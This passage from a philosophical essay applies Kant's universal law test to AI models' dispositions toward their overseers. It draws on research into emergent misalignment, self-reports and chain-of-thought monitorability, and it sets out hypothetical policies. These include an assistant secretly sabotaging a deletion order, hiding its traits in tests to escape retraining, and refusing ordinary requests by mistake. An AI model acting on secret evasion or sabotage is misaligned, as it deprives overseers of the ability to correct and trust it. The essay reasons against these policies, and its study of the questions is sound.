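Inoculation prompting did at least as well as O'Brien and colleagues' method in most of their comparisons, and they do not claim to have improved on it. Their method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion. Documents about a mode in which an AI relates everything to baking also reduced misconduct somewhat, so the meaning of the documents explains only part of the effect. More documents did not always help, since risky advice was least common with 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of these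 documents and rose again with 1.8 billion. The researchers have no clear explanation of the mechanism.

### What changes inside the model

When the training text and a handful of tests don't show what a model has learned, researchers can look at its internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's activity down into 2.1 million features, each active for some kinds of text and not for others. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice, then turned each of the most likely candidates up or down.

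Of the ten features that stood out, one was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because it responded most strongly to texts by certain unpleasant characters. They propose that training on narrow bad behaviour activates a general type of character that the model had already learned about from human writing.

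Another explanation, from *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This explanation is probably incomplete, because Wang and colleagues got similarly high misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the distance between a model's internal activity on each prompt and its average activity on the bad training examples. The closer a prompt was to the examples, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved on it. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73. Models instructed to act as an evil persona showed no such pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning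 does something other than switch the model to a new character.

Li and colleagues also changed the form of the examples while keeping their content. Bad medical advice in the form of a computer program caused less misalignment than the same advice in ordinary conversation, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent across all the datasets they reworked. A morally unimportant difference in format can thus change the disposition a model learns. This makes it harder to believe that the models in the teaching experiment were responding only to whether the user was deceived.

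Distance explains conditional misalignment well, since a question about a fishing trip is presumably close to a recipe for fish. But it mainly helps predict where misconduct will appear. Training on secure code caused no misconduct anywhere, even though the requests were the same as those in the insecure code data, so the content of the replies must matter too.

The two groups also disagree about whether the same internal change lies behind different cases. Li and colleagues found one direction of internal activity linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and another in a model trained on bad medical advice. The two directions had almost nothing in common, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it worse. This is a reason not to assume that every misaligned model has the same fault, but it does not refute the toxic persona finding, because Li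 and colleagues used different models and a different method from Wang and colleagues.

This work is useful for finding a maxim because it tests what causes a model's behavior. If turning a feature down stops the misconduct, the feature was helping to produce it. But researchers still have to interpret the feature. They chose the label "toxic persona" after looking at the texts that activated it most, and "sarcastic villain" or "contempt for the reader" might have fitted many of the same texts. Anscombe's problem about how to describe an act therefore also applies to features, though researchers can test rival labels for a feature on new texts.

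### Asking the model

It takes less work to ask the model what it tends to do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to prefer risky options, then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking". Other researchers trained GPT-4o to give randomly chosen weights to the features of each option. It later reported the weights accurately, though it had not observed its own choices.

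According to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models with emergent misalignment describe themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training improves their behaviour. These self-reports were clear for models trained on wrong answers to trivia questions, but weaker and less consistent for models trained on code. The study recommends using self-reports to supplement behavioural tests.

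The results of *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) are more discouraging. Training made models from four families better at predicting their own answer to a single prompt, but no better at knowing how they tend to behave across situations. This may not contradict the earlier results, which mostly concern a single strong trait that researchers had just trained into a model. Most of what one would want to know about a model in ordinary use is less conspicuous than such a trait.

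A maxim requires knowledge of one's general disposition. A model might correctly predict that it would refuse the clerks' invoice but be unable to report whether it refuses all false documents or only those it classifies as deceptive.

### Reading its reasoning

Many recent models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. This looks like a more promising source of maxims than an explanation requested later, because the model produces it while working on the request. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding it for bad answers. Before this training, its reasoning often included statements that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes included references to other characters, including a "bad boy persona" and "AntiGPT". These references would give a reader good grounds for suspicion, but they were only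 occasional, so their absence would have proved little.

Written reasoning also seems to be getting less informative in at least one leading model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing to selected customers in September 2026. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought compared with earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

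Much of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it says Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to violate security and safety restrictions. These findings are reassuring about Astra's behaviour, but identifying its maxim also requires knowing the goal behind that behaviour.

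Part of the concern is Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read how a model reached its answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, called for an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable. Without one, researchers may have to infer a model's goals mostly from its behavior in tests.

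## Testing dispositions to disobey

If a researcher knows enough about a model to state its disposition to disobey as a maxim, including the goal, Kant's test should give a verdict on it. Kant wrote a good deal about obedience, and most of it favours obeying.

### Kant on orders and rebellion

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant distinguishes public and private uses of reason. A person uses his reason publicly when he writes as a scholar for the reading public, and Kant says this use must always be free. He uses it privately when he acts in a civil post, where it may be narrowly restricted. An officer must therefore obey an order and may not argue on duty about whether it is sensible, but he may publish his criticisms of the military service.

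A clergyman must likewise teach his church's doctrines, including some that he would not fully endorse, though he may criticise them in print. But if he thought the doctrines contained something opposed to the essence of religion, Kant says he could not continue in good conscience and would have to resign. He would do this openly rather than stay in the pulpit and quietly preach something else. A model cannot resign, but it can decline a task and give its reasons.

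Kant is harsher in his later work on law, translated as *Kant's Philosophy of Law*. If a ruler breaks the law, for instance by taxing people unequally, his subjects may complain but may not offer "active resistance", and they must endure even abuse that seems unbearable. A right to resist would require a public law permitting it, and that law would make the people sovereign over the ruler they are subject to. Kant also asks who would judge a dispute between the people and the ruler, since the people would be judging their own case. He does allow a parliament to refuse some of the government's demands, and he thinks that never refusing would be a sure sign of corruption.

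Near the end of the book, Kant says that obeying whoever has power over you is a categorical imperative, but only in what "is not opposed to morality". This suggests that a subject has to endure injustice but may refuse an order to commit it.

Kant also finds the formal execution of a king more horrifying than an assassination. The assassin makes an exception to a law, while people who put their king on trial and execute him turn the violation into a principle. A trained disposition to resist is closer to the execution, because it is a standing policy for every case of a certain kind.

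Wit (1999), in *Kant and the Limits of Civil Obedience*, quotes Nicholson's reconstruction of Kant's argument against rebellion. The rebel's maxim is to resist the sovereign whenever this can prevent injustice. If everyone acted on it, they would will justice by ending the sovereign's unjust acts, but also will its absence by denying him the authority that justice depends on. Wit objects that this treats the ruler, a human being, as if he were the law itself, in which case his death would amount to a revolution. Moral law and state law can also conflict, and Wit thinks no principle settles such conflicts in advance, so citizens have to judge each case.

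The distinction between the ruler and the law is useful for AI too. A manager who gives a model orders is like the ruler, and the arrangements by which people correct models are like the law. A model that refuses the manager's order to destroy evidence leaves those arrangements intact, but a model that evades retraining undermines them.

Kant proposes a quicker test in his essay on perpetual peace. An act that affects other people's rights is unjust if making its maxim public would defeat the agent's purpose. Rebels fail this test. Nobody could found a state on the condition that the people may sometimes use force against its head, because he would then not be its head. Rebels therefore have to keep their maxim secret. The head of state can announce that he will put ringleaders to death, because he is too powerful for the announcement to harm him.

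Kant recognised that a maxim can pass the publicity test and still be unjust, since someone with far superior power has no need to hide his plans. A weak model that had to hide its plan to resist would fail the test, but a model that nobody could stop could announce the same plan and pass.

### Who counts as everyone

Kant's moral law holds for all rational beings. When the universal law test is applied to a model, "everyone" could also mean all AI systems, or only the instances of that model. Whether a maxim passes can depend on which group is meant.

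Suppose a small company sells bookkeeping by an AI model through an online marketplace, and all 500 instances of the model overstate the accuracy of their work to win customers. If "everyone" means those 500 instances, the maxim passes, because customers still believe such reports when nearly all other bookkeepers are honest. If it means all AI systems, the maxim fails, because customers stop believing AI bookkeepers. If it also includes human bookkeepers, the maxim fails because nobody's report wins customers.

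Restricting "everyone" to one model's instances has the same effect as adding "when I am an instance of this model" to the maxim's circumstances. The result is a tailored maxim, like the siren rule for ambulance number 41. The 500 instances win customers only because other bookkeepers are honest, so the test has to include those bookkeepers too.

For the same reason, actually copying a model is different from willing a universal law. Copying changes how many systems behave in a certain way. Korsgaard reads the universal law test as a test of whether a reason is sufficient. If wanting customers is a good enough reason for this model to exaggerate, it is good enough for anyone who wants customers. This holds whether the model has one instance or a million.

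Copying a model resembles Kant's imagined world in one respect. Pruss (2000) points out in *Kantian Maxims and Lying* that people in that world do what the maxim describes through natural causes, whether or not they act on the maxim themselves. Shared weights have a similar effect. But people in the imagined world also know the law, so lenders know not to trust a needy borrower's promise. Overseers may know nothing about a disposition that a million instances share.

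A test of how models respond to their overseers can include all rational beings if the circumstances are described generally enough. For example, "When someone with authority over my work gives me an instruction" applies to models, officers, nurses and clergymen. Even if models are not rational beings, a person can ask whether he could will that everyone in that position, himself included, behave as the model does.

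### Four policies for one order

Suppose a court has ordered a firm to hand over its accounts, and a manager tells the firm's AI assistant to delete them. Here are four maxims the assistant might have. In these maxims, "judge" and "trust" are shorthand for patterns in how the model responds.

| Policy | Circumstances | Act | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free resistance | I judge an instruction wrong | Disobey by any effective means | Prevent the wrong |
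| Open refusal | An instruction would involve me in a grave and evident wrong | Decline and say so | Take no part in it |
| Secret evasion | I trust my values more than my overseers' | Secretly evade their correction | Keep acting on my values |
| Constant obedience | My overseers give me an instruction | Carry it out | Keep them in control |

Under free resistance, the assistant might pretend to delete the accounts and send a copy to the court, and many people would approve. But if everyone had this policy, a nurse who disagreed with a prescription would swap the drug and sign for the original, and a payroll clerk who thought the directors were overpaid would deliberately lose their salary payments. Employers would know this and would leave no one alone with drugs or payrolls. Free resistance therefore fails at the third step, as a contradiction in conception, because subordinates can only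 carry out this kind of sabotage if their employers trust them, and employers no longer would.

Korsgaard's point about violence, that to want something is to want to be secure in having it, also applies here. Someone who prevents a wrong presumably wants it to stay prevented, but in a world where everyone acts on the maxim, the next subordinate who judges differently can undo his work.

One could reply that if managers can't trust anyone to delete the accounts, the accounts are safe, so the goal is achieved. Korsgaard defended "help the poor" against Bradley in much the same way. The reply is good if the goal is only to stop this deletion, but weaker if the goal is to prevent wrongs in general, because swapping a patient's drugs is also a wrong. Free resistance would still fail at the fourth step, since anyone with plans needs other people to carry out instructions reliably, but a failure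 there yields only an imperfect duty. How strictly the test forbids free resistance therefore depends on how we describe the resister's goal.

Under open refusal, the assistant tells the manager that it won't delete the accounts and does nothing more. If everyone did the same, each would still avoid taking part, so the maxim passes the third step. Refusal also works better when more people do it. The manager can get around a single refusal by asking a junior clerk or starting a new conversation with another instance, but if they all refuse, he has to delete the accounts himself.

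Open refusal also seems to pass the fourth step, because anyone might be the victim of a grave wrong and would then want people to refuse to take part in it. No one needs to hide the policy, either. Kant adds that maxims which need publicity to achieve their end agree with both politics and right. Open refusal comes close to being such a maxim, since it includes telling the manager.

However, a maxim with such a modest goal easily passes the third step. "When a task bores me, I will decline it, in order not to do it" passes too. It fails only at the fourth step, because nobody can will that surgeons and bus drivers stop whenever they are bored. Open refusal passes the fourth step only because it is limited to grave and evident wrongs, which are rare enough that people can still rely on one another.

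Secret evasion concerns the correction of the model, not a single instruction. Suppose the developer plans to retrain the assistant to be less suspicious of managers, and the assistant hides its suspicion in tests so that the developer will think it doesn't need retraining. If everyone who trusted their own values more than their overseers' did this, overseers would stop trusting good behaviour in tests. Hiding would then no longer prevent correction, so the maxim fails at the third step for nearly the same reason as the false promise. It also fails the publicity test, because the developer would retrain any assistant that announced this maxim.

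But overseers can't see which assistants trust their own values more, just as Edith Marlow couldn't see who had dreamt of a heron. If only one model in 10,000 trusted its own values more, overseers might reasonably go on trusting their tests, and the evasion would work. Shared weights weaken this objection somewhat, because an overseer who catches one instance of a model learns something about all the others. The objection still has some force, because a whole model could be a rare exception among models. Overseers might also depend on a system so heavily that they couldn't replace it, whatever they learned about it.

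The fourth step provides a better reason to reject secret evasion. A system can be confident in bad values, so an assistant that willed this law would will that every confident system escape correction, including those whose values it finds appalling. If it cares about what happens in the world and not only about its own conduct, it would be willing the defeat of its own values. But this argument again yields only an imperfect duty, which seems too weak a prohibition on deceiving one's overseers.

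An assistant that always obeys deletes the accounts. If everyone always obeyed their overseers, the overseers would stay in control, so the maxim passes the third step. It fails the fourth because an overseer may one day want the property or life of the person who wills this law, and that person has willed that nobody refuse an order to take them. Kant's own command to obey did not require this much, because it excluded whatever is opposed to morality.

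A defender of constant obedience might answer that courts and voters restrain overseers better than a machine's scruples would. A rational person could then will that all AI systems obey, as long as human beings remained free to refuse. The argument is serious if "everyone" means all AI systems. But if it means all rational beings, judges, soldiers and clerks must obey too, which removes the human restraint the defender relied on.

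### What follows when a maxim fails

The failure of constant obedience does not by itself show that a model has a duty to disobey sometimes. O'Neill's rule for deriving duties compares a maxim with a contrary, meaning a maxim that could not be a universal law at the same time, though both might fail to be one. If the maxim passes the universal law test and its contrary fails, one must act on the maxim. If both pass or both fail, acting on either is merely permissible.

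*On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* argues that this rule contradicts itself because a maxim has many contraries. Suppose that "never help anyone" and "help white supremacists to kill" both fail, while "help their intended victims to survive" passes. Acting on either failed maxim is then merely permissible when the two are compared with each other, but forbidden when that maxim is compared with helping the victims.

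The policies for the accounts run into the same difficulty. Constant obedience and free resistance both fail the test, so comparing them would make it permissible to delete the accounts out of constant obedience. Comparing constant obedience with open refusal instead would make the deletion forbidden and the refusal obligatory. One could call a maxim obligatory only if all its contraries fail, but there are infinitely many. For example, the assistant might also ask what the court has ordered or refer the matter to the firm's lawyer.

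The results therefore show only that an agent must not adopt constant obedience as its policy and that it may adopt open refusal. They don't show that it must refuse whenever it could ask a question instead, and they don't justify sabotage.

The same article points out that a person whose behaviour fits a description need not be acting on the corresponding maxim. Similarly, if an assistant carries out 1,000 harmless instructions, its behaviour fits both a disposition to obey every instruction and a disposition to openly refuse harmful ones, just as two rules fitted the same four training requests about invoices and receipts.

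### Real wrongs and apparent wrongs

Free resistance depends on what the agent judges to be wrong, while open refusal, as stated, depends on what is wrong. Pruss argues that this difference matters. He thinks Kantian maxims normally have the form "when C holds, do A" and not "when I believe C holds, do A", because someone deciding what to do thinks "I am in C", not "I believe that I am in C". Maxims also express what people value, and someone who wants to learn from the wise wants her teachers to be wise, not just to seem wise to her.

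Pruss's most useful example is a rich philanthropist who wants to fund worthwhile research but cannot tell it from quackery. He argues that her maxim must be to fund research that really is worthwhile, rather than whatever she believes is worthwhile. His reason is that a friend who exposed one of her scientists as a quack would clearly be helping her follow her maxim, which would not be true if the maxim were only about her beliefs.

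In another example, the wording of the maxim changes the verdict. A drug cures an unpleasant disease but kills people who have a rarer one, which even well-trained doctors mistake for it. A doctor is permitted to prescribe the drug to patients she knows have the first disease, in order to make people happier. But if every doctor prescribed it to patients she *thinks* she knows have that disease, the deaths would cause more unhappiness than the cures relieved. Pruss concludes that stating the maxim in terms of belief gives the wrong verdict on a doctor who does know.

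Training seems able to install only the version about belief. Suppose that managers at two firms send a model the same text, asking it to delete last year's accounts. A court has asked for one firm's accounts, while the other firm is just clearing space. Because the input is identical, the model is equally likely to refuse either request, however its developer trained it. Its disposition can respond to signs of a grave wrong, but not to a grave wrong that shows no signs in the input.

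But a human clerk with only that text couldn't tell the two cases apart either, and Pruss's doctor has to rely on symptoms. If the clerk and the doctor can have maxims about how things really are, depending on evidence doesn't prevent a model from having them. The philanthropist is different because she would treat correction as help. A developer could train a model to ask about the accounts when the answer matters, to drop its refusal when the manager shows that no court is involved, and to accept retraining aimed at its mistakes. Such a model would behave much as if its maxim were about real wrongs, whether or not it cares about them as a person might.

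Secret evasion is still hard to defend if its maxim applies only "when my values really are better than my overseers'". An agent with that maxim would need help finding out whether they are, and the overseers' tests and corrections are part of that help. Evading them makes sense only if the agent's own confidence is enough to show that its values are better.

Both versions of a maxim are useful for judging a model. The version about real wrongs gives a standard for calling a refusal a mistake, as the developer's text did in the case of the clerks' invoice. But it can't be used to estimate how often mistakes will happen, because in the world Pruss imagines, everyone in C does the act, even people who don't know they are in C. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs the version about belief, which includes the mistakes.

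### Five thousand mistaken refusals

Some invented figures show how much the two versions can differ. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 instructions, of which 100 are gravely wrong. It catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other 999,900.

| Model's response | Gravely wrong instructions | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 95 | About 5,000 |
| Complies | 5 | About 994,900 |

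A model that refused every gravely wrong instruction and no others would refuse 100 times. This one refuses about 5,095 times. It correctly handles 99.5 per cent of the instructions that are not gravely wrong, but gravely wrong ones are so rare that fewer than 2 per cent of its refusals are right.

Whether the mistakes defeat the policy depends on its goal. The goal of open refusal is to take no part in grave wrongs, and the model achieves this in 95 cases out of 100. The mistaken refusals annoy the people who receive them, but they don't make the model take part in any more wrongs.

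If the goal is to make things better overall, as it is for Pruss's doctors, mistakes count against it. Let H be the average harm that the model prevents by rightly disobeying, and h the average harm that it causes by mistakenly disobeying. The policy does more good than harm only if

95H > 5,000h,

which means that H must be more than about 53 times h. Open refusal could easily meet this condition, because a mistaken refusal may cost someone only ten minutes. Secret sabotage could easily fail it, because ruining a harmless job can do serious damage.

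Even then, the result would be bad, but it wouldn't be the kind of contradiction Korsgaard describes. The false promise fails only when everyone adopts the policy of making such promises. But a single instance that handles 10,000 of these instructions would average about one right refusal and 50 mistaken ones. If its mistakes do more harm than its successes prevent, the policy defeats its purpose even if nobody else adopts it. The same seems true of the doctor, whose prescriptions would do harm on average even if no other doctor prescribed the drug.

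Secret sabotage does lead to a contradiction, because it works only if people don't check for it. If the model sabotaged the jobs it now refuses, it would spoil about one job in 200, and nobody would know which. Once people knew that every assistant did this, they would check everything, and the sabotage would stop working. The errors give people more reason to check, but they don't cause the contradiction. When a model refuses openly, its overseers can see all 5,095 refusals and look into them.

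Shared weights also make mistaken refusals harder to get around. A customer refused by a confused clerk can ask another one, but another instance of the same model is likely to misread the request in the same way.

### Which wrongs are grave and evident

Open refusal passes the universal law test because it covers only grave and evident wrongs, but this limit brings back the problem of relevant descriptions. Deleting the accounts is both destroying evidence and clearing disk space, and under the second description there is nothing to refuse. The test can't determine which description is relevant, because the maxim being tested already includes the word "wrong". We need a theory of moral relevance from somewhere else, as Timmons did.

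A trained model may also misjudge which wrongs are grave. If its training examples were mostly about fraud, it might refuse to round up an invoice but agree to reveal a witness's address. Its refusals might even depend on an irrelevant detail, like the fish in the recipe experiment. Its developer could still claim that it declines grave and evident wrongs. That maxim would pass the universal law test, but passing is not evidence that the model follows it.

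"Evident" is ambiguous too. If it means evident to the model, the maxim is about what the model believes and leads to the 5,000 mistakes. If it means evident to any competent person with the same information, other people can check whether the model was right.

A developer might also make the model refuse only in clearer cases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model then wrongly refused 100 instructions instead of 5,000, and correctly refused to take part in 80 grave wrongs instead of 95. Nearly half of its refusals would be right, but it would take part in 15 more grave wrongs. Kant's test doesn't settle whether that is an improvement.

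Kant's question to rebels about who is to be the judge also applies to refusals, but it is less troublesome there because an assistant that refuses, unlike a rebel, decides only for itself and not for everyone else. The manager can take the matter to someone who can read the court order and correct the assistant if it was mistaken.

### The murderer at the door

Open refusal may not be enough when the person giving the instructions is a criminal. Suppose a man has broken into a hospital's computer system to find a woman he intends to kill. He asks the hospital's assistant, one ward at a time, whether she is there. At first the assistant has no reason to suspect him, and it truthfully says no for five wards. It discovers his plan just as he asks about the sixth, where she is. If it refuses to answer, he will know where to look, so only a lie would protect her.

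This resembles the case of Bill, the murderer at the door who asks for Sara. Korsgaard's defence of the lie, as Pruss reports it, relies on the murderer assuming that nobody knows he is a murderer. He may know that everyone lies to murderers, but he thinks the person who answers the door takes him for an ordinary visitor, so he doesn't expect a lie.

Pruss replies that this works only if the maxim is to lie when you *believe* you are speaking to a murderer. If the maxim is to lie when you *are* speaking to a murderer, then under the universal law everyone the murderer speaks to lies to him, whether or not they know what he is. The murderer knows his own intention, so he can infer that the answer is false, and the lie fails. Pruss concludes that the universal law test forbids the lie. He leaves open whether we should accept that verdict, soften it by counting fewer falsehoods as lies, or take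 it as a reason to reject Kantian ethics.

On Pruss's reading, the hospital's assistant may not lie to the intruder. This is hard to accept and weakens the test's case against other deceptive disobedience, since a test that forbids this lie may forbid too much elsewhere. One could answer that the intruder is not one of the assistant's overseers, so deceiving him doesn't damage the trust that correction depends on. This distinction is sensible, but it comes from an account of who has authority over the assistant, which the universal law test doesn't provide.

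The version about belief may permit the lie, but a model that lies to everyone it takes for a murderer will sometimes lie to worried relatives. At error rates like those above, it would lie to far more relatives than murderers. A developer might therefore train its models not to lie even to apparent murderers, knowing that in some rare case a person could die because of it. That decision would be based on results, and Kant did not think results could justify or condemn a maxim.
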